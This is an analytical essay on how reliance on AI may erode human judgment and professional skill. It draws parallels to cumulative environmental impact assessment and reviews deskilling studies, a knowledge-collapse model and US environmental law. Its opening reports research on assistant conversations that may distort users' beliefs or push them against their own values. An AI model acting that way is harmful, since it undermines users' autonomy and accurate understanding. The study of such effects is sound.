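
There is some evidence that people like deferring to AI. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) analysed 1.5 million conversations with Claude, an AI assistant made by Anthropic, where two of the four researchers work. They looked for conversations that might distort users' beliefs or lead users to judgments or actions that conflict with their own values. In a separate set of conversations that users had rated, those with a moderate or severe potential to do this received a higher share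 of positive ratings than average. The researchers suggest that users' immediate approval may be a poor guide to their long-term interests, but that the ratings might also reflect a lasting human wish to defer. Some users later regretted sending messages that Claude had drafted for them, saying things like "it wasn't me".

Environmental law also deals with people who damage what they depend on. Katrina Kuh's *When Government Intrudes* (2012) cites estimates that American households put as much mercury into wastewater as all large industrial plants combined, and that individuals produce 32 per cent of the country's yearly carbon dioxide emissions. Kuh found that governments regulate much individual behaviour without provoking privacy objections, although many lawyers had assumed that people would find direct rules unbearably intrusive. Such objections might still defeat rules on what people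 do at home. She also found that people resist direct rules more broadly because these make all their costs and inconvenience visible. Indirect measures, such as planning towns so that residents drive less, are common and widely accepted.

Collecting information about individuals is a separate problem. *Environmental Privacy* (Kuh, 2015) concludes from cases on the enforcement of hunting rules that the public interest can outweigh privacy even if each person's behaviour does harm only in combination with other people's. But the state had a clear and strong interest in those cases. Kuh thinks governments would have to show both that the harm matters and that they need the information to reduce it. A government that wanted to read people's chatbot conversations would struggle to show either.

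The freedom objection is therefore persuasive for private use. A review should leave private conversations alone and rely on voluntary surveys and anonymous totals, even though it would miss a lot. The objection is much weaker at work. Caseworkers use the software because their agency bought it, and claimants had no say. The four clinics that kept all their scan readers didn't choose to lose the region's reserve either. Testing whether staff can do a job unaided is also less intrusive than tracking how they think, and many professions already require examinations.

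Some staff may still feel watched. Nelson reports that communities in Nepal and Tanzania were hostile to wildlife cameras and drones, and suggests that involving local people in monitoring may help. An agency could similarly let its caseworkers help design the tests, and it could promise not to use the results to dismiss anyone.

### Skills can come back

People can relearn a lost skill from books, but they can't simply choose to bring back an extinct species. They also may not need to relearn the skill. Sharma and colleagues don't consider it disempowering to lose the ability to navigate by the stars while gaining satellite navigation (GPS). In their view, losing a skill disempowers people only if they needed it to see the world accurately, judge by their own values or act on those values.

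The U.S. Naval Academy dropped celestial navigation from its curriculum in 1998 and restored it in 2015 out of concern that an enemy could disrupt GPS. This supports the sceptic, since a large institution noticed a gap and filled it. However, the skill had never died out. The U.S. Merchant Marine Academy had taught it throughout, because its students needed it for a licensing examination.

How fast a skill returns depends on how many people can still teach it. Suppose each experienced scan reader can train one new reader at a time, training takes five years, and nobody retires. A region that needs 100 readers and still has 50 can recover in five years. If it has only five, recovery takes 25 years, because their number has to double five times. If it has none, it must find teachers elsewhere, and it may not find any if other regions bought the same software.

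A hospital that has closed its training programme would also need to find money, supervisors and suitable cases to restart it, and few students would spend five years preparing for a job that no longer exists. Simulators or AI tutors might speed this up, but someone would still have to check that the students had learned to read scans correctly.

Extinction is also an unusually extreme comparison. Cumulative assessments often concern things that can recover, such as forests, groundwater and city air, and agencies assess them because recovery may be slow or expensive. The reversibility objection justifies worrying less about skills that people can relearn in a few weeks, and accepting some late corrections. It is much weaker for a skill that few people can still teach, so a review should record both how many people can practise each skill and how many can teach it.

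### Who decides what counts as an impact

An environmental assessor may measure how much a factory pollutes a river, but people mainly care about the illness and spoiled crops that follow. *Algorithmic Impact Assessments and Accountability* (Metcalf, Moss and colleagues, 2021) distinguishes such harms from "impacts", which are measurable stand-ins that people construct so that institutions can act on the harms. People construct an impact by choosing what to measure and estimating what would have happened without the project, so whoever makes those choices largely determines what the assessment can find.

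Metcalf and colleagues give two examples of measures that stood in for harms and missed important ones. In 2018 Facebook had a consulting firm assess its effects on human rights in Myanmar. The firm's report listed effects on rights such as security and privacy but, they say, did not mention the refugee crisis that Facebook was accused of contributing to, in which 650,000 Rohingya fled to Bangladesh. In Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, officials used software to help decide which reports of child abuse to investigate. The software predicted whether someone would report the child again and whether the county would place the child in foster care. Those events are easier to record than abuse, but they are not the same as abuse, and an abused child whom nobody reports doesn't appear in the data.

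The same could happen to human judgment if a benefits agency reported only the share of decisions that a person had signed. Metcalf and colleagues also warn that organisations that assess themselves tend to decide what the law requires of them, so a convenient figure like this could become the accepted measure.

No assessor can prove that a list of impacts is complete, a problem that Metcalf and colleagues call the "assessor's regress". An assessment is adequate if it detects the possible harms, but assessors learn what those harms are from the assessment itself. Christian Sandvig, an American scholar of algorithms, told Canadian legislators in testimony reproduced on openparliament.ca that he feared many of AI's harms are impossible to foresee, whereas impact assessment is based on the assumption that someone can assess them. He noted that many scandals involving computer systems produced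 results nobody would have wanted, but allowed that an assessment might have made some developers think harder and build something different.

Metcalf and colleagues still think assessment can be worthwhile. They think the regress can end in practice if experts from several fields and the people affected agree on which harms to measure, and if an outside body can demand changes to the system. *A relationship and not a thing* (2022) argues that impact assessment is often the right tool for harms that are diffuse, uncertain and possibly new. Selbst similarly considers it most useful when effects are unknown and hard to measure, and the people best placed to study them have too little reason to do so.

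Sandvig's doubt applies most strongly to a study that a developer completes once, before release. *Dynamic Documentation for AI Systems* (2023), which takes environmental impact statements as a model, argues that documents about AI need to change over time. Nelson likewise recommends adjusting rules as evidence comes in, but warns that people may think it unfair to face new duties after making their plans.

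Starting from the resource also reduces the need for foresight. A biologist who counts a river's trout every year will notice a decline even if nobody predicted its cause. An agency that regularly tested its caseworkers on unaided decisions would also notice a decline in their skill, whichever product was responsible. But the biologist would learn nothing about an insect that nobody thought to count. The choice of what to measure therefore has large consequences, and neither software companies nor the agencies that buy from them should make it alone.

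### A wrong that doesn't add up

Apart from any concern about skills, some people object to automated decisions because they believe that a machine wrongs people by judging them, even if it judges them correctly. Orwat, Bareis and colleagues (2024), in *Normative Challenges of Risk Regulation of Artificial Intelligence*, explain this through human dignity, which European law treats as inviolable. The "object formula" forbids treating a person as a mere object for other people's goals. Software may breach it by scoring people on data about groups they resemble, without considering anything else about their situation. Orwat and colleagues note that Article 22 of the GDPR originally aimed to stop algorithms from treating people as mere objects of assessment.

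If this is right, an agency can't add up the wrongs and trade them off. Suppose an agency reports that software alone decided 4 per cent of its claims, below a threshold of 5 per cent. It has still wronged every one of those claimants, and treating the other 96 per cent properly doesn't make up for that. Each person holds the right individually, but a threshold would let the agency violate it in a set share of cases.

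The AI Act offers some evidence that assessment can weaken rights in this way. Providers of high-risk systems must reduce the risks to fundamental rights until the remaining risk is "acceptable", language that Oxford Law Blogs (2025) calls "the idiom of product safety, not a bill of rights". Almada and Petit warn in *The EU AI Act* that the law, by mixing product safety with rights protection, may deliver too little of both. Smuha's earlier work supplies much of the case for assessment, but Smuha and Yeung (2025), in *The European Union's AI Act*, question whether providers should decide which risks are acceptable when other people bear them. They expect the Act's fundamental rights impact assessment to become a box-ticking exercise, partly because the law provides for an automated tool to simplify it.

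Supporters can reply that counting wrongs doesn't imply tolerating them. A prison inspectorate can count assaults by guards without suggesting that some number of them is acceptable. In *Yahey*, the court added up decades of industrial damage to enforce the community's treaty rights. The review proposed for AI would also measure people's ability to judge, which the right to a human decision depends on. Orwat and colleagues think a human overseer should consider each person's circumstances and explain the decision to them, but an overseer who has never decided a case alone may be unable to do this.

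People also disagree about whether a machine's judgment always offends dignity. Orwat and colleagues acknowledge that human officials treat people as numbers too, and that nobody has yet turned dignity into criteria precise enough for a risk assessment. They see quantifying risks to rights and adding them up as value choices, and call for political debate about who should make those choices.

A review of human judgment can survive the dignity objection, but the objection should restrict how agencies use the review. A law could state that a favourable total does not excuse a breach of one person's rights, and that an agency cannot offset the breach by treating someone else better. Without such a rule, an agency might cite its good average against a claimant whose case no human had heard.

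### Where AI is easier to assess than a river

AI delegation is in some respects easier to study than pollution, because AI systems often record how people use them, whereas rain washes fertiliser off a field without leaving a record of how much. According to Oxford Law Blogs, the AI Act will require organisations that use high-risk systems to keep logs. To protect users' privacy, Sharma and colleagues analysed their 1.5 million conversations using a tool that groups and summarises them. Fewer than one in 1,000 had a severe potential to distort a user's beliefs. Among rated conversations, the share with a moderate or severe potential to disempower users appeared to rise between late 2024 and late 2025. The researchers don't know why, and the kind of people who rate conversations may have changed.

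The logs have a more basic limitation. For privacy reasons, the researchers could examine only single conversations, and they chose to study what happened to users rather than what users were still able to do. A log can show that a caseworker asked for a recommendation and accepted it in four seconds, but not whether the caseworker could have decided the claim alone. Relying only on logs would be like counting the truckloads of soil in the marsh example without visiting the marsh. The logs are still worth studying, but someone also has to test what caseworkers can do without the AI.

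A few suppliers also serve a great many users. Sharma and colleagues cite more than 800 million weekly users for ChatGPT alone in 2025. Nelson notes that monitoring many small sources of harm can cost more than monitoring a few large ones. If 150 benefits offices use the same product, a regulator could ask its supplier for one set of comparable figures instead of persuading every office to keep matching records. The supplier might refuse by claiming the figures are commercially sensitive, an excuse Nelson also finds among polluters. The supplier would also have no figures for organisations that run openly available models on their own computers.

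Suppliers can also change their products much faster than thousands of farmers can change how they use fertiliser. A single update could make scan-reading software wait until the doctor has recorded a conclusion. The region with 20 clinics could try this in ten of them, chosen at random, and test all the doctors a year later on scans with known diagnoses. If the doctors in those ten clinics did better, the region would have good evidence that the order of the two readings affects skill. Environmental agencies rarely get such a clean comparison, because rivers differ from one another and an agency would not pollute a random selection of them to measure the effect.

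## Whether human judgment can run down, and whether the loss can be measured

"Human judgment" has more than one meaning. A trial in 20 clinics could show how well doctors read scans without software, but that would measure only one of them. Loose terms also cause trouble in environmental law. In *Conceptualization*, a chapter on how laws define what they protect, Nelson (2025) points out that a law on "air quality" leaves officials to decide which pollutants matter, whereas a law on fine particles is clear about what it covers. Definitions that involve people are especially prone to this ambiguity, and "human judgment" is at least as vague as "air quality".

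### Four things a review could track

A review could track individual competence, meaning how well a person does a task without AI. It could track a profession's shared knowledge, including its textbooks, written-up cases and what its teachers can pass on. It could measure the share of decisions people still make unaided. Or it could test whether people can notice and reverse a machine's wrong answers while leaving its right answers alone.

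| What to track | Possible indicator | How the indicator could mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Individual competence | Scores on cases with known answers, taken without AI | People may concentrate harder in a test than at work |
| Shared knowledge | New cases written up, questions answered in public, number of people able to teach | A quiet forum may mean that the common questions already have answers |
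| Share of decisions made unaided | Software logs and anonymous staff surveys | Logs miss the chatbots on people's own phones |
| Ability to check and reverse a machine | Share of planted errors that reviewers catch, and of correct answers that they wrongly overrule | At work, reviewers may lack the time or authority to act on their doubts |

The share of decisions people make unaided is the easiest thing to count, but it is a poor guide to their ability because the two can change separately. If doctors use software for 90 per cent of their patients, the other 10 per cent may be enough to maintain their skills.

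Someone who can solve a case alone may still defer to a machine after seeing its answer. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026) reviews studies of doctors who used AI for diagnosis. In some of them, accuracy fell sharply when the AI made a wrong suggestion, and even doctors trained in AI literacy followed bad advice. Doctors can also make the opposite mistake of disregarding good advice. In one randomised trial, doctors with access to GPT-4 scored 76 per cent on diagnostic reasoning and doctors without it scored 74 per cent, but GPT-4 alone scored 92 per cent. A high rate of overruling the machine could therefore mean that reviewers are catching its errors or that they are rejecting correct answers.

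### How shared knowledge could collapse

Shared knowledge could run down even if AI helps every person who uses it. In *AI, Human Cognition and Knowledge Collapse*, Acemoglu, Kong and Ozdaglar (2026) use a mathematical model to show how this might happen. They assume that a good decision needs both general knowledge, such as how a disease works, and knowledge of the particular case, such as one patient's symptoms. People who study their own case also produce a little general knowledge that others can use. For example, if a software engineer fixes a rare bug and the solution appears on a public forum, other engineers benefit, but the engineer's own reward comes almost entirely from having a working program.

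Accurate AI advice about the particular case gives people that reward without the effort, so they sensibly make less effort and produce less of the public by-product. A large stock of general knowledge encourages effort, because someone who understands a disease learns more from examining a patient.

General knowledge also goes out of date, as new diseases appear and laws change. The model represents the stock by a number, X, which measures how precisely the community knows a general state of the world that keeps shifting. The stock in the next period follows from this equation:

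*1/X(next) = 1/(X + E) + S*

E is the amount that everyone's effort adds to the stock of knowledge, and S is the rate at which knowledge goes out of date. The stock is measured as precision, so its reciprocal is uncertainty. Effort reduces the uncertainty, and the passage of time then adds S to it.

Suppose the stock X is 5, effort E adds 1.667 to it, and going out of date adds uncertainty S of 0.05. Effort raises the stock to 6.667. Uncertainty is one divided by the stock, so it is now 0.15. Going out of date raises the uncertainty to 0.20, which brings the stock back to 5, so the stock holds steady.

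If AI halves everyone's effort, reducing E to 0.833, X falls to about 4.52 after one period and keeps falling towards 3.69, a level at which the community has lost about a quarter of what it knew. X levels off there because precise knowledge loses more than vague knowledge does as it goes out of date, so a smaller stock takes less effort to maintain.

This calculation holds effort at half its old level, but in the model people reduce effort further as general knowledge shrinks. If E had always been a third of X and AI cut it to a sixth, X would settle at 2.86. If E fell more sharply as X shrank, X might never settle. The second column of the next table follows from the equation, but the effort figures are invented.

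| Stock (X) | Contribution needed to hold it steady | Contribution before AI | Contribution after AI halves it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1.67 | 1.67 | 0.83 |
| 4 | 1.00 | 1.30 | 0.65 |
| 3 | 0.53 | 0.70 | 0.35 |
| 2 | 0.22 | 0.20 | 0.10 |
| 1 | 0.05 | 0.02 | 0.01 |

Before AI, a community whose stock had dropped to 3 or 4 would contribute more than was needed to maintain it, and the stock would climb back to 5. At 2, the community would contribute slightly too little and the stock would slide towards zero, so there is a tipping point just above 2. After AI, people contribute too little at every level, and even a community that starts at 5 ends up with nothing.

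Acemoglu and colleagues prove that such a collapse requires two conditions. The first is that effort responds very strongly to its reward, so that a 1 per cent smaller reward reduces effort by more than 4 per cent. This threshold comes from the case where X is already small. If X then halves, the contribution needed to maintain it falls to a quarter, but the reward for effort falls by only about 30 per cent. Effort falls faster than the contribution needed only if its response to the reward exceeds the 4 per cent threshold.

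The second condition is that AI advice is accurate enough. Below a certain accuracy, a community can either keep a high stock or lose all of it, depending on where it starts, and better AI raises the tipping point. Above that accuracy, the community loses the stock wherever it starts. If effort responds less strongly than the first condition requires, there is no tipping point, but better AI still steadily erodes the stock.

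The paper is theoretical and doesn't estimate how strongly effort responds to reward in any real profession. The first condition is demanding, since it implies that a 10 per cent fall in reward would cut effort by more than a third. That seems unlikely among doctors, who must complete years of training whatever software is available, as the paper notes. It is more plausible for unpaid work such as answering strangers' questions online.

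Some evidence suggests that such work has declined. Acemoglu and colleagues cite studies that found less activity on Stack Overflow, a site where programmers answer each other's questions, and less reading and writing of Wikipedia articles on subjects that ChatGPT covers well. Both studies measured activity rather than knowledge. To show that the stock of knowledge had shrunk, researchers would need evidence that programmers with a new problem are now less likely to find a correct answer.

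### Making AI less accurate on purpose

Acemoglu and colleagues suggest that a regulator could preserve the incentive to learn by adding random errors to AI's personal recommendations. If the stock of knowledge had fallen below the tipping point, the regulator would first block these recommendations until that stock recovered, then allow them permanently, but only up to the accuracy that makes people best off in the long run. A community with enough knowledge could skip the block. *Will AI lead to the collapse of collective knowledge?* (2026), the MIT Stone Center's summary for general readers, adds that other ways of reducing reliance on AI might also work.

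The case for this policy depends on the model averaging welfare over an endless future. A temporary moratorium does not lower that average, even if it lasts 20 years and patients receive worse diagnoses during that time.

The regulator would also need to know the right cap quite precisely. In very large communities where collapse is possible, the best accuracy is at least 80 per cent of the accuracy that causes the collapse. A regulator who aimed for the best level but set the cap 25 per cent too high would therefore cause the collapse. A cap also makes answers worse for everyone, including people who would never have contributed to general knowledge. Having doctors record their own reading first would preserve their effort without making answers worse.

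The model better supports a less controversial remedy, sharing more of what people learn. If AI halves effort but twice as much of the resulting knowledge reaches other people, E returns to 1.667 and the stock stays at 5. In the model, better sharing always makes people better off, but with diminishing returns, because in large communities each doubling in size raises the AI accuracy they can tolerate by only a fixed amount.

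### Grandmothers, proofs and tenants

Everyone in the model is alike and lives for one period. Robbins, in *Your LLM needs a grandmother*, objects that this leaves out older experts, and compares them to the grandmothers who, in anthropologists' accounts of human evolution, spent their later years keeping children alive. The main work of senior practitioners may be to teach, correct others and write standards, and AI does not remove their reasons for doing so. If they contributed 0.1 each period and everyone else contributed nothing, X in the worked example would settle at 1.37 instead of zero.

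Robbins has found a real gap, but a floor of 1.37 is low for a community that used to have 5. If beginners stop learning, nobody will replace today's senior experts when they retire, so those experts only delay the decline by a generation. Acemoglu and colleagues cite a related model by the economist Enrique Ide, in which automating entry-level tasks slows long-run growth because novices no longer learn beside experts.

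AI may also produce general knowledge itself. An extension of the model adds this knowledge to E, which keeps the stock from falling to zero. In the example, an AI contribution of 0.833 would fully replace the lost human effort. Acemoglu and colleagues expect AI to produce such knowledge mainly where a computer can verify the answer. They cite a program that learned the board game Go by playing against itself, another that searched for faster ways to multiply matrices, and systems that prove theorems with proof-checking software.

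In mathematics, then, new knowledge no longer depends on human effort in the way the basic model assumes. But a benefits tribunal has no equivalent of a proof checker for deciding whether a claimant is honest. Even in mathematics, a correct proof adds to shared knowledge without making any mathematician better at judging proofs, so shared knowledge could grow while individual competence declined.

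The collapse also depends heavily on the model's assumption that advice about a particular case is worthless to people who lack general knowledge. But in the earlier eviction example, tenants who knew no housing law still gained from a chatbot that found their defence. If people can use good advice without understanding it, their decisions may stay good long after their general knowledge has gone. They would then depend on the advice being right, and the model leaves out systematic errors that a knowledgeable person might catch.

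The model also contains no deskilling in the usual sense, because no one in it lives long enough to lose a skill. Studies of how AI affects the competence of individual doctors or pupils therefore neither confirm nor refute the model.

### What happened to doctors

The best-known evidence comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor uses a camera to search the large bowel for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. Software can mark suspicious spots on the screen as the doctor works. Researchers judge doctors by their adenoma detection rate, the share of examinations in which they find at least one adenoma.

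*Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk et al., 2025) studied four Polish centres that introduced AI software for colonoscopy in late 2021. The centres used the software on some days and not others, so the researchers could compare unaided examinations from the three months before its introduction with those from the three months after. The 19 doctors had each performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies and had an average of 28 years' experience. Their unaided detection rate fell from 28.4 per cent of 795 examinations to 22.4 per cent of 648. Given the margin of error, the fall could be anywhere from 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points.

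Other changes could explain some or all of the fall in detection rates. Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme in January 2022, which freed the centres to take more patients from their waiting lists, and the number of examinations in the study rose from 795 to 1,382. The later patients may have differed from the earlier ones in ways the researchers could not adjust for. Nobody recorded how long the doctors spent looking. Zhou (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, considers this omission important because inspection time could strongly affect detection. The largest falls came at the two centres with the highest initial rates, which might have been returning to normal after a few unusually good months. The number of advanced adenomas doctors found per examination did not change.

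After the software arrived, doctors using it found adenomas in 25.3 per cent of patients, still fewer than they had found without it in the autumn. Perhaps their skill had declined so much that the software couldn't make up the difference. But busier doctors or healthier patients would also lower detection rates, both with and without the software.

Three months is a short time to lose a skill built over 28 years. Budzyń and colleagues suspect that the doctors became less motivated and focused when working without the software. If so, they may have lost a habit of attention rather than an ability, and attention might return more easily.

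A later Norwegian trial, *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026), tested whether the effect lasts. The researchers followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies, first without AI software, then with it, then without it again. They counted the examinations in which a doctor found a polyp at least 5 millimetres wide.

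| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI was removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| 7 inexperienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

The software helped the inexperienced doctors while they had it. After adjusting for differences between patients, Pedersen and colleagues found no significant lasting change in either group. For the experienced doctors, the results are consistent with a modest decline, but not with one as large as the main Polish estimate. Still, the trial could have missed a decline in the doctors' ability to spot growths under 5 millimetres, and three of the inexperienced doctors performed only 14, 17 and 25 examinations in the last phase.

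Pedersen and colleagues point out that they tested doctors after the software had gone, whereas the Polish doctors were still using it on other days. The loss might therefore be temporary. But a Japanese study makes it less likely that timing explains the whole difference. *Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection* (Okumura and colleagues, 2025) examined a centre that put the software in half of its examination rooms for three years. As in Poland, the doctors worked both with and without it during the same period, but their unaided detection did not decline. Those with high rates at the start even improved. The study covered 4,712 matched patients and 53 doctors, according to the *Author commentary on Taishi Okumura et al* (2026). However, ordinary experience over the three years could have hidden a loss caused by the software.

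Sánchez found direct evidence of clinical deskilling only in the Polish study, and considers it a signal that needs testing rather than a demonstrated effect. *Bridging the Precancerous Gap in Colorectal Cancer*, another 2026 review, calls the studies inconsistent, which is fair. AI may reduce experienced doctors' unaided performance in some workplaces, but nobody has shown that it usually does, or that the reduction lasts.

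### Learners who let AI do the work

The evidence is stronger for people who are still learning. Bastani and colleagues (2025), in *Generative AI without guardrails can harm learning*, ran an experiment with nearly 1,000 high-school pupils in Turkey. Compared with pupils who had no chatbot, those who practised mathematics with an ordinary one solved 48 per cent more practice problems but scored 17 per cent lower on a later exam without AI. A second version of the chatbot gave teacher-designed hints without giving away the answer. Pupils who used it did far better in practice than those with no chatbot, and about as well in the exam.

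Programmers show a similar pattern. *How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (Shen and Tamkin, 2026) reports an experiment in which 52 programmers completed tasks with a software library that was new to them. Those who could use an AI assistant averaged 50 per cent on a quiz afterwards, compared with 67 per cent for those who could not, and did not finish the tasks significantly faster. Participants who asked the assistant for explanations tended to learn more than those who had it write the code.

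The effect can appear quickly. In *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (2026), 168 people answered reading-comprehension problems. About half had AI help at first, which the researchers then took away. On the last three problems, those who had lost the help solved 76 per cent, compared with 89 per cent for those who had never had it, and they skipped more problems. Earlier experiments with mathematical problems gave similar results. As with the Polish doctors, part of the loss may be in willingness to try.

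People can also learn from AI. Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond (2025), in *Generative AI at Work*, studied more than 5,000 customer-support agents, some of whom received AI suggestions for what to write to customers. The suggestions raised the number of problems agents resolved per hour by 15 per cent on average, and novices gained most. When the system broke down, agents who had used it still worked faster than they had before they got it, which suggests they had learned from it.

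These agents still read each suggestion, chose whether to use it and dealt with the customer's reply, whereas the pupils with the ordinary chatbot could copy an answer and move on. Together, the studies suggest that learners lose most when AI removes the step they would have learned from, and may lose nothing when it coaches them through that step. A review based only on how many people use AI would miss this difference.

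### From individuals to a society

None of these experiments measured a society's judgment, and multiplying their results by the number of AI users would not measure it either. The pupils scored 17 per cent lower on one exam in one subject. They might have caught up by the following term, or spent the time they saved learning something else.

Average competence can also be a misleading measure of the reserve other people depend on. The region with the 20 clinics needs 40 of its 100 scan readers to be able to work without software. If 50 of them specialise in reading without it and the other 50 lose the skill entirely, average competence halves but the region still has its reserve. If all 100 get only 5 per cent worse and fall just below the standard for working alone, the average barely changes but the region has no reserve left.

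A society can also lose competence without any individual losing a skill. In a hypothetical profession of 1,000 people with 40-year careers, 25 people retire and 25 join each year. Current members score 100 on a test taken without AI and continue to do so until they retire. New members, who train with AI, score 70. The profession's average would fall to 92.5 after ten years and 70 after forty. A study that tested the same experienced people before and after AI arrived would find no deskilling, because the whole loss comes from replacement. This is one reason the Norwegian results for experienced doctors offer only limited reassurance.

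To show that a society is losing a skill, and not only some individuals, researchers would therefore need evidence that many people in an occupation use AI in a way that weakens the skill, that the loss lasts, that new recruits do not make up for it, and that other people rely on the skill. So far they have good evidence of short-term losses among some learners, mixed evidence about experienced doctors, and almost none about whole professions.

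### Losing the comparison group

A slow decline is hard to see if people keep changing what they compare it with. Ecologists speak of "shifting baselines" when each generation treats the damaged environment it grew up with as normal. Nelson warns that laws can build in the same error by judging each new project against the conditions just before it. Current conditions may also conceal harm already under way. For example, pumping from a well can take decades to lower groundwater at a distant point. Similarly, if a hospital stopped training doctors this year to work unaided, it might not see a shortage of senior doctors until the 2040s.

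In the Polish figures, AI's apparent effect depends on the baseline. Doctors using the software found adenomas in 25.3 per cent of patients. The unaided rate in the same months was 22.4 per cent, so AI appears to have added 2.9 percentage points. But the same doctors with AI were finding 3.1 points fewer than the 28.4 per cent they had found unaided before the software arrived.

Budzyń and colleagues suggest that some trials may have overstated AI's benefits by comparing it with unaided doctors whose performance had already declined from using AI. Zhou replies that this is hard to support without checking whether the unaided doctors in each trial had used AI before. As the software spreads, fewer trials will be able to find doctors who have never used it.

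Unaided examinations are also disappearing. The American Gastroenterological Association's *AI colonoscopy tool boosts adenoma detection in VA network, study finds* reports a survey of 124 doctors in the US health system for veterans. About three-quarters said they used the software in more than 80 per cent of screening and surveillance colonoscopies. To have a good chance of detecting a fall as large as the Polish one, researchers would need about 820 unaided examinations from before and another 820 from after. If each doctor performs 200 examinations a year, 20 of them unaided, each set would take 41 doctors a year to produce. Even those examinations would not be a fair sample if doctors switch the software off mainly for easy patients, or only when it breaks.

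Researchers could ask more doctors to work unaided, but doing so becomes harder to justify as AI improves. In a Swedish trial with more than 100,000 women that Sánchez describes, AI-supported reading of breast scans found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, against 5.0 for standard reading by two people. A hospital could hardly withhold that benefit from patients to keep a comparison group.

Recorded cases avoid this problem. A profession could collect several hundred scans or videos whose correct diagnosis is known, test a random sample of its members on them without AI, and repeat the test every few years. That would give it a fixed baseline, much as European law compares a protected habitat with its condition on the day the site was designated. Testers could also plant wrong AI answers in some cases to see who notices. They would need to replace cases gradually as diseases and equipment change,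 while keeping enough old ones to compare scores across years.

Such a test measures what doctors can do when they know someone is watching. It would miss the loss that Budzyń and colleagues suspect, in which doctors who could still find an adenoma no longer look as hard. To detect that loss, a hospital would also have to examine ordinary unaided work, perhaps by having a second doctor review recordings of a few randomly chosen examinations.

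Recorded cases also work as tests only where someone eventually learns the right answer. A laboratory can confirm that a growth was an adenoma, but there is no comparable way to confirm that a judge gave a fair sentence or that a caseworker was right to believe a claimant. For such decisions, testers could ask a panel of experienced people to agree on an answer and check how often others match it. But the panel's standards may shift too, especially once its members have spent their careers working with AI. The first panels should write down their reasons while they still include people who learned to decide without AI.

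## Who would have to count the effects of other people's decisions

A profession could test its members' unaided skills every few years, but somebody would have to pay for the tests, add up the results and report them to the next hospital that wanted to buy the software. The 1978 NEPA rules gave the equivalent job to whichever agency was deciding on a permit, even if others had caused most of the harm. American law has since largely dropped that duty, and some of the reasons for dropping it would also apply to hospitals and benefits offices.

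### A railway, its oil wells and its refineries

The Uinta Basin, a rural area of Utah, produces a waxy crude oil. In 2020 a coalition of seven Utah counties asked the Surface Transportation Board, the federal agency that approves new railways, for permission to build an 88-mile line from the basin to the national network. Trains could carry the oil to refineries on the Gulf Coast, and companies would have a reason to drill more wells.

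The Board held six public meetings, collected more than 1,900 comments and produced a 3,600-page environmental impact statement, according to Law Week Colorado's *Court Opinion*. The Board studied how the line would affect water, wildlife, noise levels and land use, but gave less attention to the wells and refineries. *Repealing Environmental Law's Magna Carta Amidst the Devolution of Environmental Law* (Lazarus, 2025) notes that the Board estimated how many wells the railway would lead to and considered some of the emissions from refining. The Board approved the line in December 2021, with conditions meant to reduce the damage.

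Eagle County, in neighbouring Colorado, and several environmental groups sued. In August 2023 the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court, ruled partly in their favour and cancelled the approval. The Board could refuse a railway if the environmental harm outweighed the transport benefits, and nobody disputed that this one was meant to expand oil production. The judges concluded that the Board could prevent the extra drilling and refining, and so had to study them properly.

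The Supreme Court reversed that decision on May 29, 2025, in *Seven County Infrastructure Coalition v. Eagle County*. All eight participating justices agreed on the result, and Justice Brett Kavanaugh wrote the majority opinion for five of them. The majority held, first, that judges must defer to an agency's reasonable choices about how much to study.

Under the second holding, an agency must study the effects of the project in front of it, which can include effects that appear later or far away, such as run-off that harms fish many miles downstream. But it need not study the effects of a separate project, even if it can foresee that its own decision will lead to one. The majority thought this especially clear where the agency has no authority over the other project, and the Board does not regulate oil wells or refineries.

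An agency now has considerable discretion over which harms it must report. Kranz and Perls (2025), in *The Future of NEPA and Federal Permitting After Eagle County*, explain that judges still decide whether an agency has authority over another project, which is a question of law. Judges will defer to the agency on whether the project is separate in time and place, which is a question of fact.

The majority also complained about delay. It wrote that NEPA had become a "blunt and haphazard tool" for stopping or slowing construction, and that as a result the country had fewer jobs, and fewer and more expensive railways, wind turbines and homes. It said agencies afraid of lawsuits were writing ever longer statements. Construction of the Utah line had still not begun, more than three years after the Board approved it. The majority's claims about the wider damage might be true, but Lazarus objects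 that the opinion cites no authority for them.

Justice Sonia Sotomayor, joined by Justices Elena Kagan and Ketanji Brown Jackson, reached the same result on narrower grounds. The Congressional Research Service's *Deference Squared* (2025) compares her reasoning with the majority's. A railway is a "common carrier", so it cannot refuse freight because of what the freight is. In Sotomayor's view, the Board therefore could not reject the line because of the harm that oil does, and studying that harm could not have changed its decision. Under this test, an agency may ignore a foreseeable effect if the law does not let it change or reject the project because of that effect. Otherwise, the agency must consider the effect unless its connection to the project is too remote.

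### What remains of the duty

*Seven County* was about one project that would encourage others, which is a different problem from many projects harming the same marsh. But the majority's reasoning could cover both, because to an official deciding on one of the 150 permits in the marsh example, the other 149 are also separate projects. The Congressional Research Service calls the decision a potential departure from the traditional review of cumulative impacts.

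The Council on Environmental Quality (CEQ) had already removed the rules that expressly required cumulative review. As its *Removal of National Environmental Policy Act Implementing Regulations* (2026) recounts, CEQ had relied on a 1977 executive order from President Carter for its power to bind other agencies. President Trump revoked that order on January 20, 2025. CEQ concluded that without it the council might lack authority to issue binding rules, and removed all of them in an interim rule that February. It made the removal final without changes on January 8, 2026.

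CEQ's chairman, Scarlett (2025), now advises agencies in the non-binding *Implementation of the National Environmental Policy Act* that they need not analyse other projects that are separate in time or place, that fall outside their authority, or that someone else would have to start. An agency may still include such projects if doing so would help it reach a reasoned decision, but it should then record why and explain where it drew the line. This makes leaving them out the easier choice, because an official who includes them has more to write and defend.

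Agencies have been rewriting their own procedures to match, and several have replaced binding regulations with guidance, according to the Harvard Environmental and Energy Law Program. In June 2026 CEQ also withdrew 18 older guidance memos, some from the 1970s.

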